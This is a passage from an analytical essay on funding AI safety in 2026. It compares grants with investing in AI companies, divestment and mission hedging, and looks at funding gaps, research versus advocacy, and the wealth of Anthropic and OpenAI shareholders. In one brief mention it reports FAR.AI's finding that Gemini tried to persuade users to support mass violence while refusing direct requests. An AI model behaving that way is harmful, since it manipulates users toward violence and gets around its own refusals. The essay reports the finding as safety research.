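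The policy also seems to cover new investments rather than the couple's older Anthropic stake, the one critics have attacked. It is a default, so Coefficient can make exceptions. If Coefficient published each exception, with the size of the stake and the reason for keeping it, outsiders could judge whether it follows the policy when the shares become very valuable.

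## How can a grant and an investment be compared?

A donor with $10 million can give it to an AI safety organisation or invest it in a company. The organisation spends the grant, while the investment may return a profit that the donor can give away. To compare the two options, the donor has to estimate how large a pool the money joins, who would have supplied it otherwise, what control it brings, whether it speeds up AI development, and how much money will be left to give away later.

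### Working through a $10 million decision

Ten million dollars is 1% of the budget of a field that spends $1 billion a year, but 0.03% of a $30 billion funding round. The ratio between these percentages is slightly larger with 2026 figures. Ten million dollars is 0.54% of the $1.85 billion in Manifund's table and 0.015% of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in one round.

These percentages measure only neglectedness, so the grant isn't necessarily 30 times as good. The donor also needs to know what a 1% change in each pool would do. Developers decide how frontier AI is built, so an extra 1% for a developer might affect the future 30 times as much as an extra 1% for safety work. If the effect were harmful, its size would be a reason not to invest.

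The donor's money may also replace someone else's. If there is a 30% chance that another funder would have paid for the same work, a $10 million grant adds an average of $7 million to that work. When more investors want to join a funding round than the company needs, the company raises the same sum with or without the donor.

In *Is impact investing impactful?*, Halstead calls an investment's counterfactual impact on a company its "additionality". Additionality is likely to be highest where ordinary investors see no profit. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) recommend funding socially useful projects that would not pay for themselves, because profitable projects have plenty of other investors.

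A $10 million investment brings almost no control over a frontier developer. At the $965 billion valuation, it would have bought 0.001% of Anthropic. In a start-up worth $50 million, it would buy a fifth of the company and perhaps a board seat. Using a stake to influence a company can also be expensive. The investment firm Engine No. 1 spent $30 million to put three climate-friendly directors on Exxon's board, when its stake was worth $40 million. The campaign did not produce a plan for cutting Exxon's emissions.

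An investment can speed up a developer's work if it provides cash the developer would not otherwise have had. Ten million dollars is too little to matter to Anthropic now, but it would have been 8% of the company's first funding round in 2021. An early investor could therefore have made far more difference, whether good or bad.

An investment that earns 7% a year turns $10 million into $14 million in five years. Waiting is better than giving now only if a dollar in five years does at least 71% as much good as a dollar today. If funding for AI safety triples in the meantime and returns to funding are logarithmic, the later dollar will do only 33% as much good. At 20% a year, the donor would have almost $25 million, but the later dollar would still have to do at least 40% as much good.

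These estimates can go into one formula. A dollar that the donor invests and later gives away is worth

(1 + r)ⁿ × v − a × h

dollars given today. Here r is the yearly return, n is the number of years, and v is the value of a later dollar compared with one given now. The share of the investment that is extra cash for the developer is a, and h is the number of grant dollars it would take to undo the harm from each dollar of that cash. The formula leaves out control, which is negligible for this donor at a frontier developer, and assumes that a grant is as likely to replace another funder's money later as now.

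The table uses hypothetical inputs, with n at five years and h at 1.

| Purchase | Yearly return | Value of a later dollar (v) | Extra cash (a) | $10M invested equals grants today of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed shares | 7% | 0.8 | 2% | $11.0M |
| Listed shares | 7% | 0.5 | 2% | $6.8M |
| New shares in an oversubscribed round | 20% | 0.5 | 0% | $12.4M |
| New shares in a round short of investors | 20% | 0.5 | 50% | $7.4M |

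Results above $10 million favour investing. The sizes of the two pools affect the answer only through v and h, so 1% and 0.03% don't appear. The third row probably overstates the case for investing, because a company with eager investors can charge them a high price, which makes an expected return of 20% optimistic.

### Does buying listed shares change a company?

Buying listed shares gives a company no cash, but it can affect the company by changing its cost of capital, the return investors demand for supplying money. If many people refuse to hold a company's shares, the price falls until the higher expected return attracts other buyers. The company then receives less for any new shares it issues, and projects that were barely worth doing no longer are. Buying shares has the opposite effect.

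Berk and van Binsbergen estimated that divestment raises the cost of capital of the firms being avoided by only 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. For a $1 billion data centre, that means having to earn another $44,000 a year. The effect is small because socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of US stock market wealth, and because the shares of the firms they avoid, about a quarter of firms, rise and fall closely with the rest of the market. Other investors will therefore hold more of those shares for very little extra return.

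"The Impact of Impact Investing" estimates that socially conscious investors would need to make up more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect. It also finds little change in share prices or the cost of capital when companies joined or left an index of socially responsible US firms.

The figure is for a broad group of firms, not for AI firms specifically. If AI shares moved less closely with the rest of the market, other investors would want more compensation for holding them, and the effect would be larger. But a donor's $10 million is a tiny fraction of the 2%.

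In one study, share prices fell when funds that wanted to reduce carbon emissions sold their shares. Gosling, in *Does divestment work?*, replies that economists already knew that large flows of money move prices, and he doubts that the study proves divestment caused companies to change their behaviour.

*Socially Responsible Divestment* (2024) points out that a lower share price might also influence managers of a company that isn't raising money, for example because many executives own shares. But according to *The Unintended Consequences of Divestment*, even large price movements would not have affected the wealth of most executives at likely targets in 2015, and most of the others would have gained from divestment. The price effect would also fade, because investors without moral objections would buy the cheap shares, earn higher returns and own a growing part of the market.

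People who want to profit from AI without speeding it up have often considered Google and Microsoft safe to own, since these companies could fund AI from their own cash. That argument weakened when large technology companies started borrowing heavily to build data centres, because a higher share price can make it cheaper for them to borrow or issue shares.

By one rough estimate, selling $300,000 of Microsoft shares has the same effect as taking $5,000 from the company, a tenth of which would have gone to AI. AI now takes a larger part of Microsoft's budget, but even the full $5,000 is only 1.7% of the $300,000, which is the basis for the 2% in the table. The person who made the estimate thought its margin of error was larger than the result.

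### Christiano's case for selling

A tiny effect can be worth having if it costs almost nothing. On these grounds, Christiano (2019) argues in *Analyzing divestment* that the first dollar of divestment is extremely effective and that many people should reduce their holdings in harmful companies.

Suppose 25 investors each own four shares in a harmful company. They dislike risk, so each additional share is worth slightly less to them than the one before. If one of them, Alice, sells her shares, the others will buy them only at a lower price. Alice loses very little on the first share she sells, because it was worth barely more to her than its price.

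If her loss grows with the square of the amount she sells, selling a tenth of her holding costs her 1% as much as selling all of it. But it has a tenth of the effect on the company, so each dollar she loses has ten times the effect.

By Christiano's estimate, an investor could give up less than $1 to reduce a harmful company's output by more than $5. The result depends on several assumptions:

- The investor starts with a portfolio that balances risk and return well.
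- Other investors will hold more of the shares only if the price falls.
- The company produces less when its share price is lower.
- Competitors don't make up for the lost output.

Critics mostly attack the second assumption. Large funds estimate what a share is worth and buy when the price drops below their estimate. If they have enough money, a small sale has almost no lasting effect on the price.

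Christiano disagrees with Berk and van Binsbergen less than it seems. Berk and van Binsbergen ask whether divestment noticeably changes what companies do, while Christiano asks whether the change is worth its cost. A rise of 0.44 basis points could have too small an effect to notice and still be worth the cost.

But divestment is cheap only in small amounts. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest about $730 billion in 2026. Even if every $1 of lost returns reduced this investment by $5, a 1% cut would cost investors about $1.5 billion, four-fifths of the philanthropic total in Manifund's table. Halstead notes that divestment can also help a political campaign, as it may have done against apartheid in South Africa, but this effect depends more on publicity than on the number of shares sold.

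### METR and Nvidia

The author of *Investing in light of AI risk* expected Nvidia's shares to soar but stayed out, believing that slower AI development would be better for humanity. In a later online discussion, an employee of the model evaluator METR argued that such investors would do far more good by buying the shares and donating the profits. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Without a pause in AI development, Nvidia will spend about $2 trillion on the AI build-out over the next couple of years. With a pause, it will spend about $1 trillion. (Most of this money would really come from Nvidia's customers.)
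2. METR has a 2.5% chance of contributing substantially to a pause if AI looks unacceptably dangerous, and its contribution would be 10%. The expected cut in the build-out is therefore 2.5% × 10% × $1 trillion = $2.5 billion.
3. If another $50 million doubled METR's effect, it would cut the build-out by another $2.5 billion, a ratio of 50 to 1.
4. If someone put $5 billion into Nvidia and half of it reached the build-out, it would add $2.5 billion. The investor could cancel this with a $50 million gift, so the shares would need to return only 1% more than other investments.

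Nvidia had beaten the S&P 500 by about 500% over five years, so the employee concluded that investing and donating was more than 100 times better.

The calculation should include the chance that AI will look unacceptably dangerous, unless the 2.5% already includes it. It also assumes $50 million can double METR's effect. The employee said METR had about 35 staff and a budget of a few million dollars, which seems low for that many people. At about $430,000 each, including computing, they would cost $15 million.

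The table covers budgets of $15 million and $50 million with different kinds of returns. The logarithmic rows assume that METR's first $1 million achieved nothing and that each doubling since then has added the same effect.

| METR's budget now | How its effect grows | Extra cut from $50M | Ratio | Gift that cancels $2.5B | Gift as share of $5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15M | In proportion | $8.3B | 167 to 1 | $15M | 0.3% |
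| $15M | Square root | $2.7B | 54 to 1 | $45M | 0.9% |
| $15M | Logarithm | $1.4B | 27 to 1 | $210M | 4.2% |
| $50M | In proportion | $2.5B | 50 to 1 | $50M | 1% |
| $50M | Square root | $1.0B | 21 to 1 | $150M | 3% |
| $50M | Logarithm | $0.4B | 9 to 1 | $2,450M | 49% |

The original ratio is close to the square-root result for a $15 million budget, so it may already allow for some diminishing returns. But in the last row, cancelling the effect of the Nvidia shares takes almost half the money invested, because METR's effect can only double if its budget grows 50-fold. An investor that large would do better to support several organisations.

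Diminishing returns matter much less for a $10 million investment. If half of it reached the build-out, the donor would have to cancel only $5 million, which would cost about $400,000 even in the last row.

The two probabilities matter more, and both are guesses. If each is ten times too high, the ratio of 50 to 1 becomes 1 to 2. The assumption that half the investment reaches the build-out is also a guess, but it probably overstates the harm from Nvidia shares. If only 1.7% reached the build-out, as in the Microsoft estimate, $5 billion in shares would add about $83 million to it, and at 50 to 1 a gift of less than $2 million would cancel that effect.

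Another participant objected that AI companies can lobby too, perhaps with as much leverage as their opponents. If Nvidia spent 1% of the extra $2.5 billion on lobbying, and each lobbying dollar led to $20 of construction, the harm would rise by a fifth.

More fundamentally, the calculation measures dollars of construction rather than risk. A pause that developers agree to because a model looks dangerous would stop the riskiest work, while a recession could cut just as much construction without making AI any safer. If a pause in one country sent the work to less careful developers elsewhere, construction could fall while risk rose. Developers might also respond to METR's findings by spending more on safety without building less, which the calculation ignores. So even if the 50-to-1 ratio is right, a dollar to METR doesn't necessarily do 50 times as much good as a dollar in Nvidia shares does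 harm.

### Mission hedging

Owning AI shares has another advantage if they rise most when safety work most needs money. For this reason, Roth Tran, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, proposed that foundations invest in industries they oppose, and called the strategy mission hedging. For example, a foundation that fights climate change would own oil shares, so it would have more to spend if the world burned more oil than expected.

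Mission hedging means holding more of an industry's shares than an ordinary investor would. In an example from *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing*, an ordinary investor puts 10% of a portfolio into Exxon, while the hedger puts in 19%. A donor who holds Nvidia only through an index fund is therefore not hedging.

*A generalized strategy of mission hedging* illustrates the benefit with a $1 million endowment and two equally likely climates. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year in full health.

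| | Mild warming | Severe warming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| QALYs per $1,000 donated | 10 | 100 | – |
| Profit from oil shares | $10,000 | $60,000 | $35,000 |
| Profit from a diversified portfolio | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| QALYs from oil shares | 100 | 6,000 | 3,050 |
| QALYs from a diversified portfolio | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |

The oil shares earn less than the diversified portfolio but do more good, because most of their profit comes when donations are most effective. This advantage is fragile, because the diversified portfolio would be better if the shares earned less than $54,000 under severe warming.

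Mission hedging works for AI only if the shares rise when AI progress is faster than expected and donations are also more useful then. Both conditions could fail. If AI advances too quickly, charities may not have time to spend the money, and *A generalized strategy of mission hedging* notes that no investment pays out usefully after a catastrophe.

*Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* found that mission hedging usually did worse than a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money. The author estimated that a simple portfolio of AI shares would have a correlation of at most 0.3 with AI progress, so it would explain no more than 9% of the variation. Semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with AI benchmark scores, barely higher than the S&P 500's 0.15.

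Those data end around 2022, before AI much affected the largest companies' share prices, so the correlation may be higher now. The author also admitted having "basically made up" the formulas for how much more useful money becomes as AI advances. Another calculation found that hedging was worth about as much as an extra 2% return a year, assuming that money is ten times as useful if powerful AI arrives soon and that AI shares would return 20% a year in that case.

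Concentrated holdings also grow more slowly when prices swing widely. A share that falls by 50% and then rises by 50% is still down 25%. If AI shares had the same average yearly return as the whole market but swung twice as much, compound growth could drop from 5% a year to 1.6%.

Other funders' investments make the risk worse. Todd warns in *AI stocks could crash* that prices could fall quickly. Much of the money for AI safety depends on AI companies' value, including the OpenAI Foundation's assets and the Anthropic stake held by Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, so a crash could shrink several funders' budgets at once. Under logarithmic returns, a marginal dollar would be worth twice as much if total giving halved, but a donor who had hedged with AI shares would have fewer dollars to give.

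If prices fell because AI progress had slowed, safety work might need less money, and the hedge would have worked as intended. That would not be true if prices fell because of high interest rates or a price war between developers. According to a comment on *A generalized strategy of mission hedging*, the philosopher William MacAskill once suggested a hedge in the other direction. Donors whose causes relied on Open Philanthropy could bet against Facebook, the source of most of Open Philanthropy's money.

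Owning the shares may also bias a donor's beliefs. One reply to Todd compared AI safety donors who own AI shares to climate donors who own oil shares. Moving the shares into a nonprofit, as Moskovitz and Tuna did, doesn't remove the bias, because a successful campaign to halt AI development would still reduce what the donor could give.

Defenders of owning AI shares question whether this bias could cost more than the profits add, since Nvidia's shares once tripled in a year. Nobody seems to have measured the bias, and donors who have it are badly placed to judge it. It matters most for people who also direct other people's money. If a grant adviser's $10 million in AI shares doubled, the adviser would have another $10 million to give, but if the bias wasted a tenth of the $200 million in grants the adviser directs, $20 million would be lost.

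## Where does the next philanthropic dollar go, and what stays short of money?

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has put much of its 2026 money into a few research organisations. A smaller donor who prefers a grant to an investment needs to know which work Coefficient does not fund, and whether a gift would increase an organisation's budget or only replace money Coefficient would otherwise have given.

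### What the biggest grants bought

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, an organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment. If Resolution reaches 80 staff, the top of its target, the grant comes to $2 million per person. Some of that probably pays for computing, because Coefficient now encourages grantees to budget for more computing and higher salaries.

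Redwood Research will get over $70 million in two years to expand its work, including on AI control (safeguards that still hold if an AI system tries to get around them). With $68 million, more than double what Coefficient gave it over the previous four years, Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity and adding programmes on the economics of AI. The $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute is meant to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety.

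These four commitments total about $308 million, almost a third of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. None of them funds a group whose main work is campaigning.

Coefficient also wants new organisations in areas where money is available but founders are missing. In September it launched Project Tailwind to find founders, and it hopes to attract staff from frontier AI companies. Manifund lists three sizes of funding: $200,000 to $2 million for an early idea, $2 million to $20 million for a new organisation, and $20 million to more than $200 million for expansion.

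### How the money divides

No database sorts all AI safety grants by type of work, but the figures for Coefficient's 2025 giving allow a rough estimate.

| Type of work | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | $157M | 38% |
| Security and field-building | $194M | 47% |
| Policy, advocacy and everything else | $58M | 14% |
| **Total in Manifund's count** | **$409M** | |

The $157 million is Coefficient's own figure. Subtracting it from the $351 million that Coefficient reports for technical safety, security and field-building leaves $194 million. The $58 million is the difference between $351 million and Manifund's count.

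The $58 million is the least certain amount because the two counts cover different sets of grants, so the true policy share could be smaller or larger.

Policy grants are easy to undercount. *Stop donating to AI safety research* (2026) counts three, based on a search of 158 of Coefficient's 2025 grants for the word "policy". A reader then named five more recipients of over $1 million each, including the research institute GovAI and the Center for a New American Security.

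Advocacy gets much less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is one of the few large funders that support campaigning about extreme risks. It recommended about $29 million for AI work in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Even if all of that had gone to advocacy, it would have been 5% of Manifund's total for the year. Advocates made up about 7% of the staff in McAleese's headcount, so advocacy probably gets less than a tenth of the money. These figures exclude political money such as Public First Action's.

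### Is staff time really the limit?

Coefficient says the main limit on its impact is staff time. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), one of its grantmakers estimates that a new colleague would direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money usually stays unspent for another year.

Coefficient has tried to use its staff's time better. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator, and Tsimerman's grant took 12 days from the first conversation. Coefficient also closed an open call for proposals so that staff could look for founders, which takes far more work per dollar than answering applications.

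Yet Manifund reports that Coefficient's careers page listed no open roles in mid-October. That is surprising for an organisation short of staff, though Coefficient also says it can hire only so many junior people before it needs more managers.

The writer Scott Alexander, who has evaluated grants for SFF, doubted the explanation. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well, including the model evaluators METR and Apollo. SFF hires part-time evaluators who move millions of dollars after a month or two of work, and he asked why Coefficient couldn't do the same. The Coefficient grantmaker gave four reasons why a good organisation might still have a funding gap:

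- It wants money from other donors so that it doesn't depend on Coefficient.
- It could use more money well, but not as well as Coefficient's other grantees.
- It has only recently found a use for more money, and Coefficient can't recheck every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting for Coefficient to investigate a renewal or expansion.

Only the last two are shortages of staff. An organisation that wants other donors would still need them even if Coefficient doubled its team, and one that falls below Coefficient's standard needs a funder with a lower standard or a different opinion. Alexander's objection therefore seems partly right. An outside donor who already knows one of these organisations well could fund it without waiting for Coefficient to hire more staff.

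In *Closing the LTFF* (2026), a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund also questioned the emphasis on staff hours, arguing that the field has a greater need to notice important ideas that others underrate. Full-time grantmaking may even hinder this, because people who run organisations or do research often develop better judgement about that work than people who read applications all day.

### Why small applicants still struggle

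In the summer of 2026 a new funding platform, grantmaking.ai, gave out $1 million. It received 581 applications and funded 33, or 5.7%, with an average grant of about $30,000. Reviewers screened out 143 applications and endorsed 91. If all 33 winners came from the endorsed group, 58 endorsed projects got nothing. Funding those 58 at the average grant size would have cost about $1.8 million, less than 0.2% of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

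Other open rounds have been about as selective. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that let people correct them, funded eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 42 grants from 654 applications, though that round covered many subjects besides AI. Its organisers turned down some applications for lack of funds and others because they couldn't evaluate the idea in enough depth.

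As with fellowships, a low acceptance rate doesn't prove that good candidates go unfunded, because people apply to several funders at once. *We're building grantmaking.ai* points out that outsiders can't tell whether a project is already fully funded or needs $30,000 to keep running for another quarter.

Small projects don't suit the way large funders work. A grantmaker who gave away $30 million a year in grants of $30,000 would have to make 1,000 grants and, at grantmaking.ai's acceptance rate, read more than 17,000 applications.

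BlueDot Impact funds individuals faster. By November 2026 it had made 1,181 quick grants averaging about $3,000, and 95 grants averaging about $59,000 to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity full-time. In September Coefficient transferred its programme for career changers to BlueDot. BlueDot gives individuals another place to apply, but part of its money also comes from Coefficient.

### What large funders leave out

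Good Ventures leaves some funding gaps because of the law and others by choice. As a private foundation, it can't contribute to political campaigns and would pay a tax on any lobbying. As an example of a gap left by choice, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cites conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy but don't suit Good Ventures.

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours listed more of these gaps in January 2025, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*. They included many think tanks outside the United States that don't want to seem under American influence, and most research on agent foundations, the theory of how rational agents reason and choose. Todd thought technical nonprofits were also short of money because Coefficient had struggled to hire people to evaluate them. That gap has probably shrunk, since Coefficient's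 funding for technical research more than tripled in 2025.

When one funder dominates a field, the whole field can neglect what that funder overlooks. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* compares this to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. An organisation that knows only one funder can pay for its expansion has a strong reason to plan work that funder likes.

The Long-Term Future Fund used to support many people whom larger funders missed. Until 2024 it made 100 to 200 grants a year, worth $5–6 million in total, but in 2025 it recorded only 20, worth $1.2 million. When it closed in August 2026, the outgoing manager said that some of the most promising grants had created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which hosted the fund. These included grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and for work close to politics. The manager had started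 to avoid grants that would cause the Centre trouble.

The fund closed partly because its managers had other work they considered more valuable. Lack of money wasn't the main reason, and the fund still had about $3.7 million. Most of that went to existing applicants through Lightcone Commons, which can fund individuals, companies and 501(c)(4)s. The rest started the Transformative AI Fund, which is meant to give quickly to young projects and accept that some will fail, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The new fund had not published any grants by 1 November.

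Small donors have lost options too. Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, which was open to the public. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says that its evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund doesn't apply to the fund's successor, which has a new team and a different scope.

SFF is willing to support controversial work, but its 2026 round has limits. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs the process, may refuse to pass on evaluators' grant recommendations, most likely when it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). SFC says it won't work with people who spread messages advocating violence, and won't recommend work that would predictably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI.

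In September SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, admitted that the process had caused confusion, delays and a "backlash from some Evaluators". SFC had declined to forward some applications that evaluators wanted to fund. It had also asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. SFC says that the panel is only advisory and that it was wrong to say in earlier messages that the panel had a veto.

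SFC prefers advisers who work in the same area as the proposed grant. They know the subject, but they may compete with the applicant for money or disagree with its strategy. If a campaign group criticises established safety organisations, some of those organisations could end up reviewing its application.

Despite the dispute, the round's Freedom Track recommended $31.2 million, compared with an estimate of $2–4 million. The Main Track recommended $13.5 million, within the $10–20 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had announced. Without a list of the blocked grants, outsiders can't tell how much funding advocacy lost. A refusal would do the most harm to campaigners with few other large funders.

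### Can outside donors do two to five times better?

In October 2025 Coefficient claimed that it could typically recommend grants to outside donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. It gave several reasons:

- Outside donors can fund good work that Good Ventures declines.
- Policy groups gain credibility from suitable donors. A conservative group benefits from conservative donors, and a group working on European policy from European ones.
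- Independent donors notice things that Coefficient misses. It was slow to expand technical research, and credits the smaller fund AISTOF with supporting some of it earlier.
- The whole field was short of money. Coefficient estimated that climate philanthropy in 2023 was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024.

Coefficient hasn't published the calculation behind the claim, and it was trying to recruit donors at the time. But it was also saying that its main funder's own marginal grants are the weaker option, which a grantmaker is unlikely to invent. Todd's estimate from nine months earlier was a little lower. He thought organisations that Good Ventures wouldn't fund had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as others to get money in a recent SFF round.

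Funding has grown a lot since then. We can update the claim with Manifund's figures if we assume that returns are logarithmic, that Coefficient and all other funders pay for entirely separate work, and that only their budgets have changed since 2025. In those figures, Coefficient's giving rises from $409 million to $1 billion, and everyone else's starts at $157 million.

| Other funders' giving in 2026 | Value of their marginal dollar compared with 2025 | Value of Coefficient's marginal dollar compared with 2025 | Updated advantage |
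|---|---|---|---|
| $852M (Manifund's figures) | 18% | 41% | 0.9 to 2.3 times |
| $480M (with the least certain figures reduced) | 33% | 41% | 1.6 to 4 times |

The advantage could have almost disappeared if Manifund's figures are right, but most of it remains under the reduced figures. The calculation is crude, because the two groups often fund the same organisations and a donor can choose better grants than the average outsider. Still, the 2025 range is not a reliable estimate for late 2026.

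Some of Coefficient's reasons are weaker now than others. Climate philanthropy's 2023 total is only five to eight times Manifund's 2026 total for AI safety. Astralis has started to fill the gap in Europe and Asia. But a conservative think tank still gains little from another grant linked to Dustin Moskovitz, however much he gives.

The claim is also about grants that Coefficient recommends to donors who ask for advice, and Coefficient invites enquiries from people who give at least $250,000 a year. Someone who gives $5,000 to a well-known research charity shouldn't expect the same advantage.

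### Research or advocacy?

"Stop donating to AI safety research" argues that research charities have plenty of money while 501(c)(4)s are badly short of it. In 2025 the research nonprofit FAR.AI secured over $30 million and the fellowship programme MATS nearly $40 million. The AI industry spent over $100 million on federal lobbying that year, while the largest AI safety 501(c)(4) spent $310,000, by the author's account.

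That comparison exaggerates the gap, because it compares one group's lobbying with a whole industry's, and the companies don't all want the same thing. It is also partly out of date. Public First Action is itself a 501(c)(4), and the $80 million it has reportedly raised could pay for much more than $310,000 of lobbying. Smaller groups may still be short of money, but ControlAI, one of the smaller groups the post recommends, accepts only gifts of $100,000 or more.

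Tax makes a gift to a 501(c)(4) more expensive. Under US rules that began in 2026, donors can't deduct the first 0.5% of their income that they give to charity, and the deduction saves top earners at most 35% of the rest. A donor who earns $5 million and gives $1 million to a research charity therefore pays:

$1,000,000 − 35% × ($1,000,000 − $25,000) = $658,750

For the same personal cost, the donor could give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4). Each dollar there would have to do about 1.5 times as much good to match the gift to the charity. Someone who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 gets no deduction, so the gift costs the same whether it goes to a charity or a 501(c)(4). State taxes and gifts of shares that have risen in value change the result.

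Michael Dickens, who has published detailed reasons for his own donations, replied that the choice between research and advocacy matters more than tax status. Several charities, including Palisade and PauseAI, also do advocacy, and he thinks most of them need money because few large funders like advocacy about extreme risks.

He favors policy work because he doubts that researchers will solve alignment in time. In 2024 he guessed that a solution might cost $100 billion and that the world would spend only $1 billion. He compared a donation to a vote, which matters most when the result is close. If total spending will fall far short of the cost of a solution, another dollar for research is unlikely to make the difference. In his rough model, policy work was worth about three times as much as technical research, and more than 1,000 times as much with somewhat more pessimistic inputs. Research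 came out ahead if there was nearly an even chance of solving alignment without government action.

Dickens acknowledged that he had chosen policy before building the model. The very wide range also suggests that the result depends mostly on how pessimistic someone already is about research. Spending has since passed his guess of $1 billion, though it remains far below $100 billion. A bigger weakness is that the comparison with voting treats alignment as all or nothing, but better tests or control methods could prevent some disasters even without a complete solution.

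Advocates reply that developers can ignore any safety method that costs them money unless a law requires it. They point to a proposed US law that would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling to certain countries. It passed the Senate in 2025 as part of a defence bill, but negotiators dropped it after Nvidia lobbied against it. This shows that the industry can defeat a bill, but not that more money on the other side would have saved it.

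Technical research sometimes changes companies' behaviour without a new law. FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to support mass violence, even though it refused direct requests for the same thing. After FAR.AI reported this, Google built its own tests and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points, according to Founders Pledge, which advises donors. Founders Pledge also says that the EU's AI Office is responsible for enforcing safety standards but can't do all the testing itself. Enforcing such a law therefore requires researchers who can build the tests.

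Donors who want political change can also give to politicians and political committees. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors in this area, wrote in an October 2025 comment on *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* that some of these gifts seemed five times as effective as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s. He gave no calculation there, and the 2026 elections offer little evidence for a figure that precise. Donors also have to accept that their names will be public.

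### When one gift replaces another

Suppose a testing laboratory needs $10 million and has raised $2 million, and a large funder has decided to cover the rest. If a new donor gives $1 million, the large funder's grant falls from $8 million to $7 million. The donation's only effect is to free $1 million for whatever the large funder supports next.

Donations from others can also allow Coefficient to give more. Coefficient says many of its best grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, such as Good Ventures. If a grantee limits Coefficient's funding to the total it gets from everyone else, another $1 million from other donors lets Coefficient give $1 million more.

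One formula covers both cases. The value of each dollar given is

(1 + f) × v − f × m

Here f is the change in the large funder's grant for each dollar the donor gives. It is −1 if the large funder gives a dollar less and +1 if it gives a dollar more. A dollar is worth v to the organisation and m in the large funder's next-best use. The table uses an assumed value of 3 for v.

| Large funder's response to a $1 gift | f | Value if it would spend the money elsewhere now (m = 1) | Value if the money would sit unused for now (m = 0.5) |
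|---|---|---|---|
| Gives $1 less | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gives $0.50 less | −0.5 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Doesn't change its grant | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Gives $1 more | +1 | 5 | 5.5 |

The same gift can be worth five times as much under one response from the large funder as under another, or 11 times as much if the large funder's money would sit unused. A shortage of grantmakers makes displacement worse, because the large funder can't quickly find another use for the money it saves. It also makes matching more attractive, because the extra money would otherwise have sat unspent.

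When several funders want the same project, Lightcone Commons charges each in proportion to the total it is giving away, so a new donor's contribution to that project always replaces some of the other funders' money. If Jaan Tallinn gives $10 million and Moskovitz $5 million, they split a $1 million project about $667,000 to $333,000. If a third donor joins with $5 million, the shares become $500,000, $250,000 and $250,000. The project gets no more money than before, and the $250,000 that Tallinn and Moskovitz save goes to projects further down their lists. The new donor should therefore judge the gift by the projects that would not have been funded without the extra $5 million, even if the donor is listed as a funder of the best ones.

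Even a restricted gift may pay for work that an organisation would have funded anyway. In 2026 Founders Pledge gave $500,000 to the FAR.AI team that builds manipulation tests for the EU. FAR.AI had secured over $30 million the year before, so it might have paid for the team without the gift. The grant added more if that money was reserved for other work, or if FAR.AI couldn't have moved money before the EU's August deadline. Before giving, a donor can ask an organisation's managers about both, and ask its largest funder whether an outside gift would change the size of the funder's next grant.

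## What changes if the wealth of Anthropic and OpenAI becomes philanthropy?

Shareholders in Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give away far more than anyone now spends on AI safety. A donor deciding in December 2026 has to guess how much of that money will arrive, how soon, and what it will pay for.

The best-known estimate comes from Ransohoff's *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026). Nan Ransohoff, who heads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, added up three pools of money in May and got about $370 billion:

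- The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. At a valuation of $850 billion, its stake was worth about $220 billion.
- Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Ransohoff assumed they held 13% of a company worth $900 billion, which makes the pledge worth about $90 billion.
- Anthropic matches its employees' donations of shares. An earlier estimate put $20–40 billion in employees' donor-advised funds when the company was worth $350 billion. Ransohoff raised this to $60 billion, near the low end of what the higher valuation would imply.

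If the owners of this money gave away 10% of it each year, that would be $37 billion. Ransohoff calls the calculation "napkin math", and most of its inputs have since changed.

### Valuations in December 2026

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November at $83 a share, which valued it at roughly $1.5 trillion. Valuations vary partly because some count only existing shares, while others add shares that employees and others are entitled to receive. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, the two methods gave $1.3 trillion and $1.8 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). On 1 December, Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) valued Anthropic at about $1.4 trillion, and cash.ch's *Presse* (2026) valued it at about $1.5 trillion.

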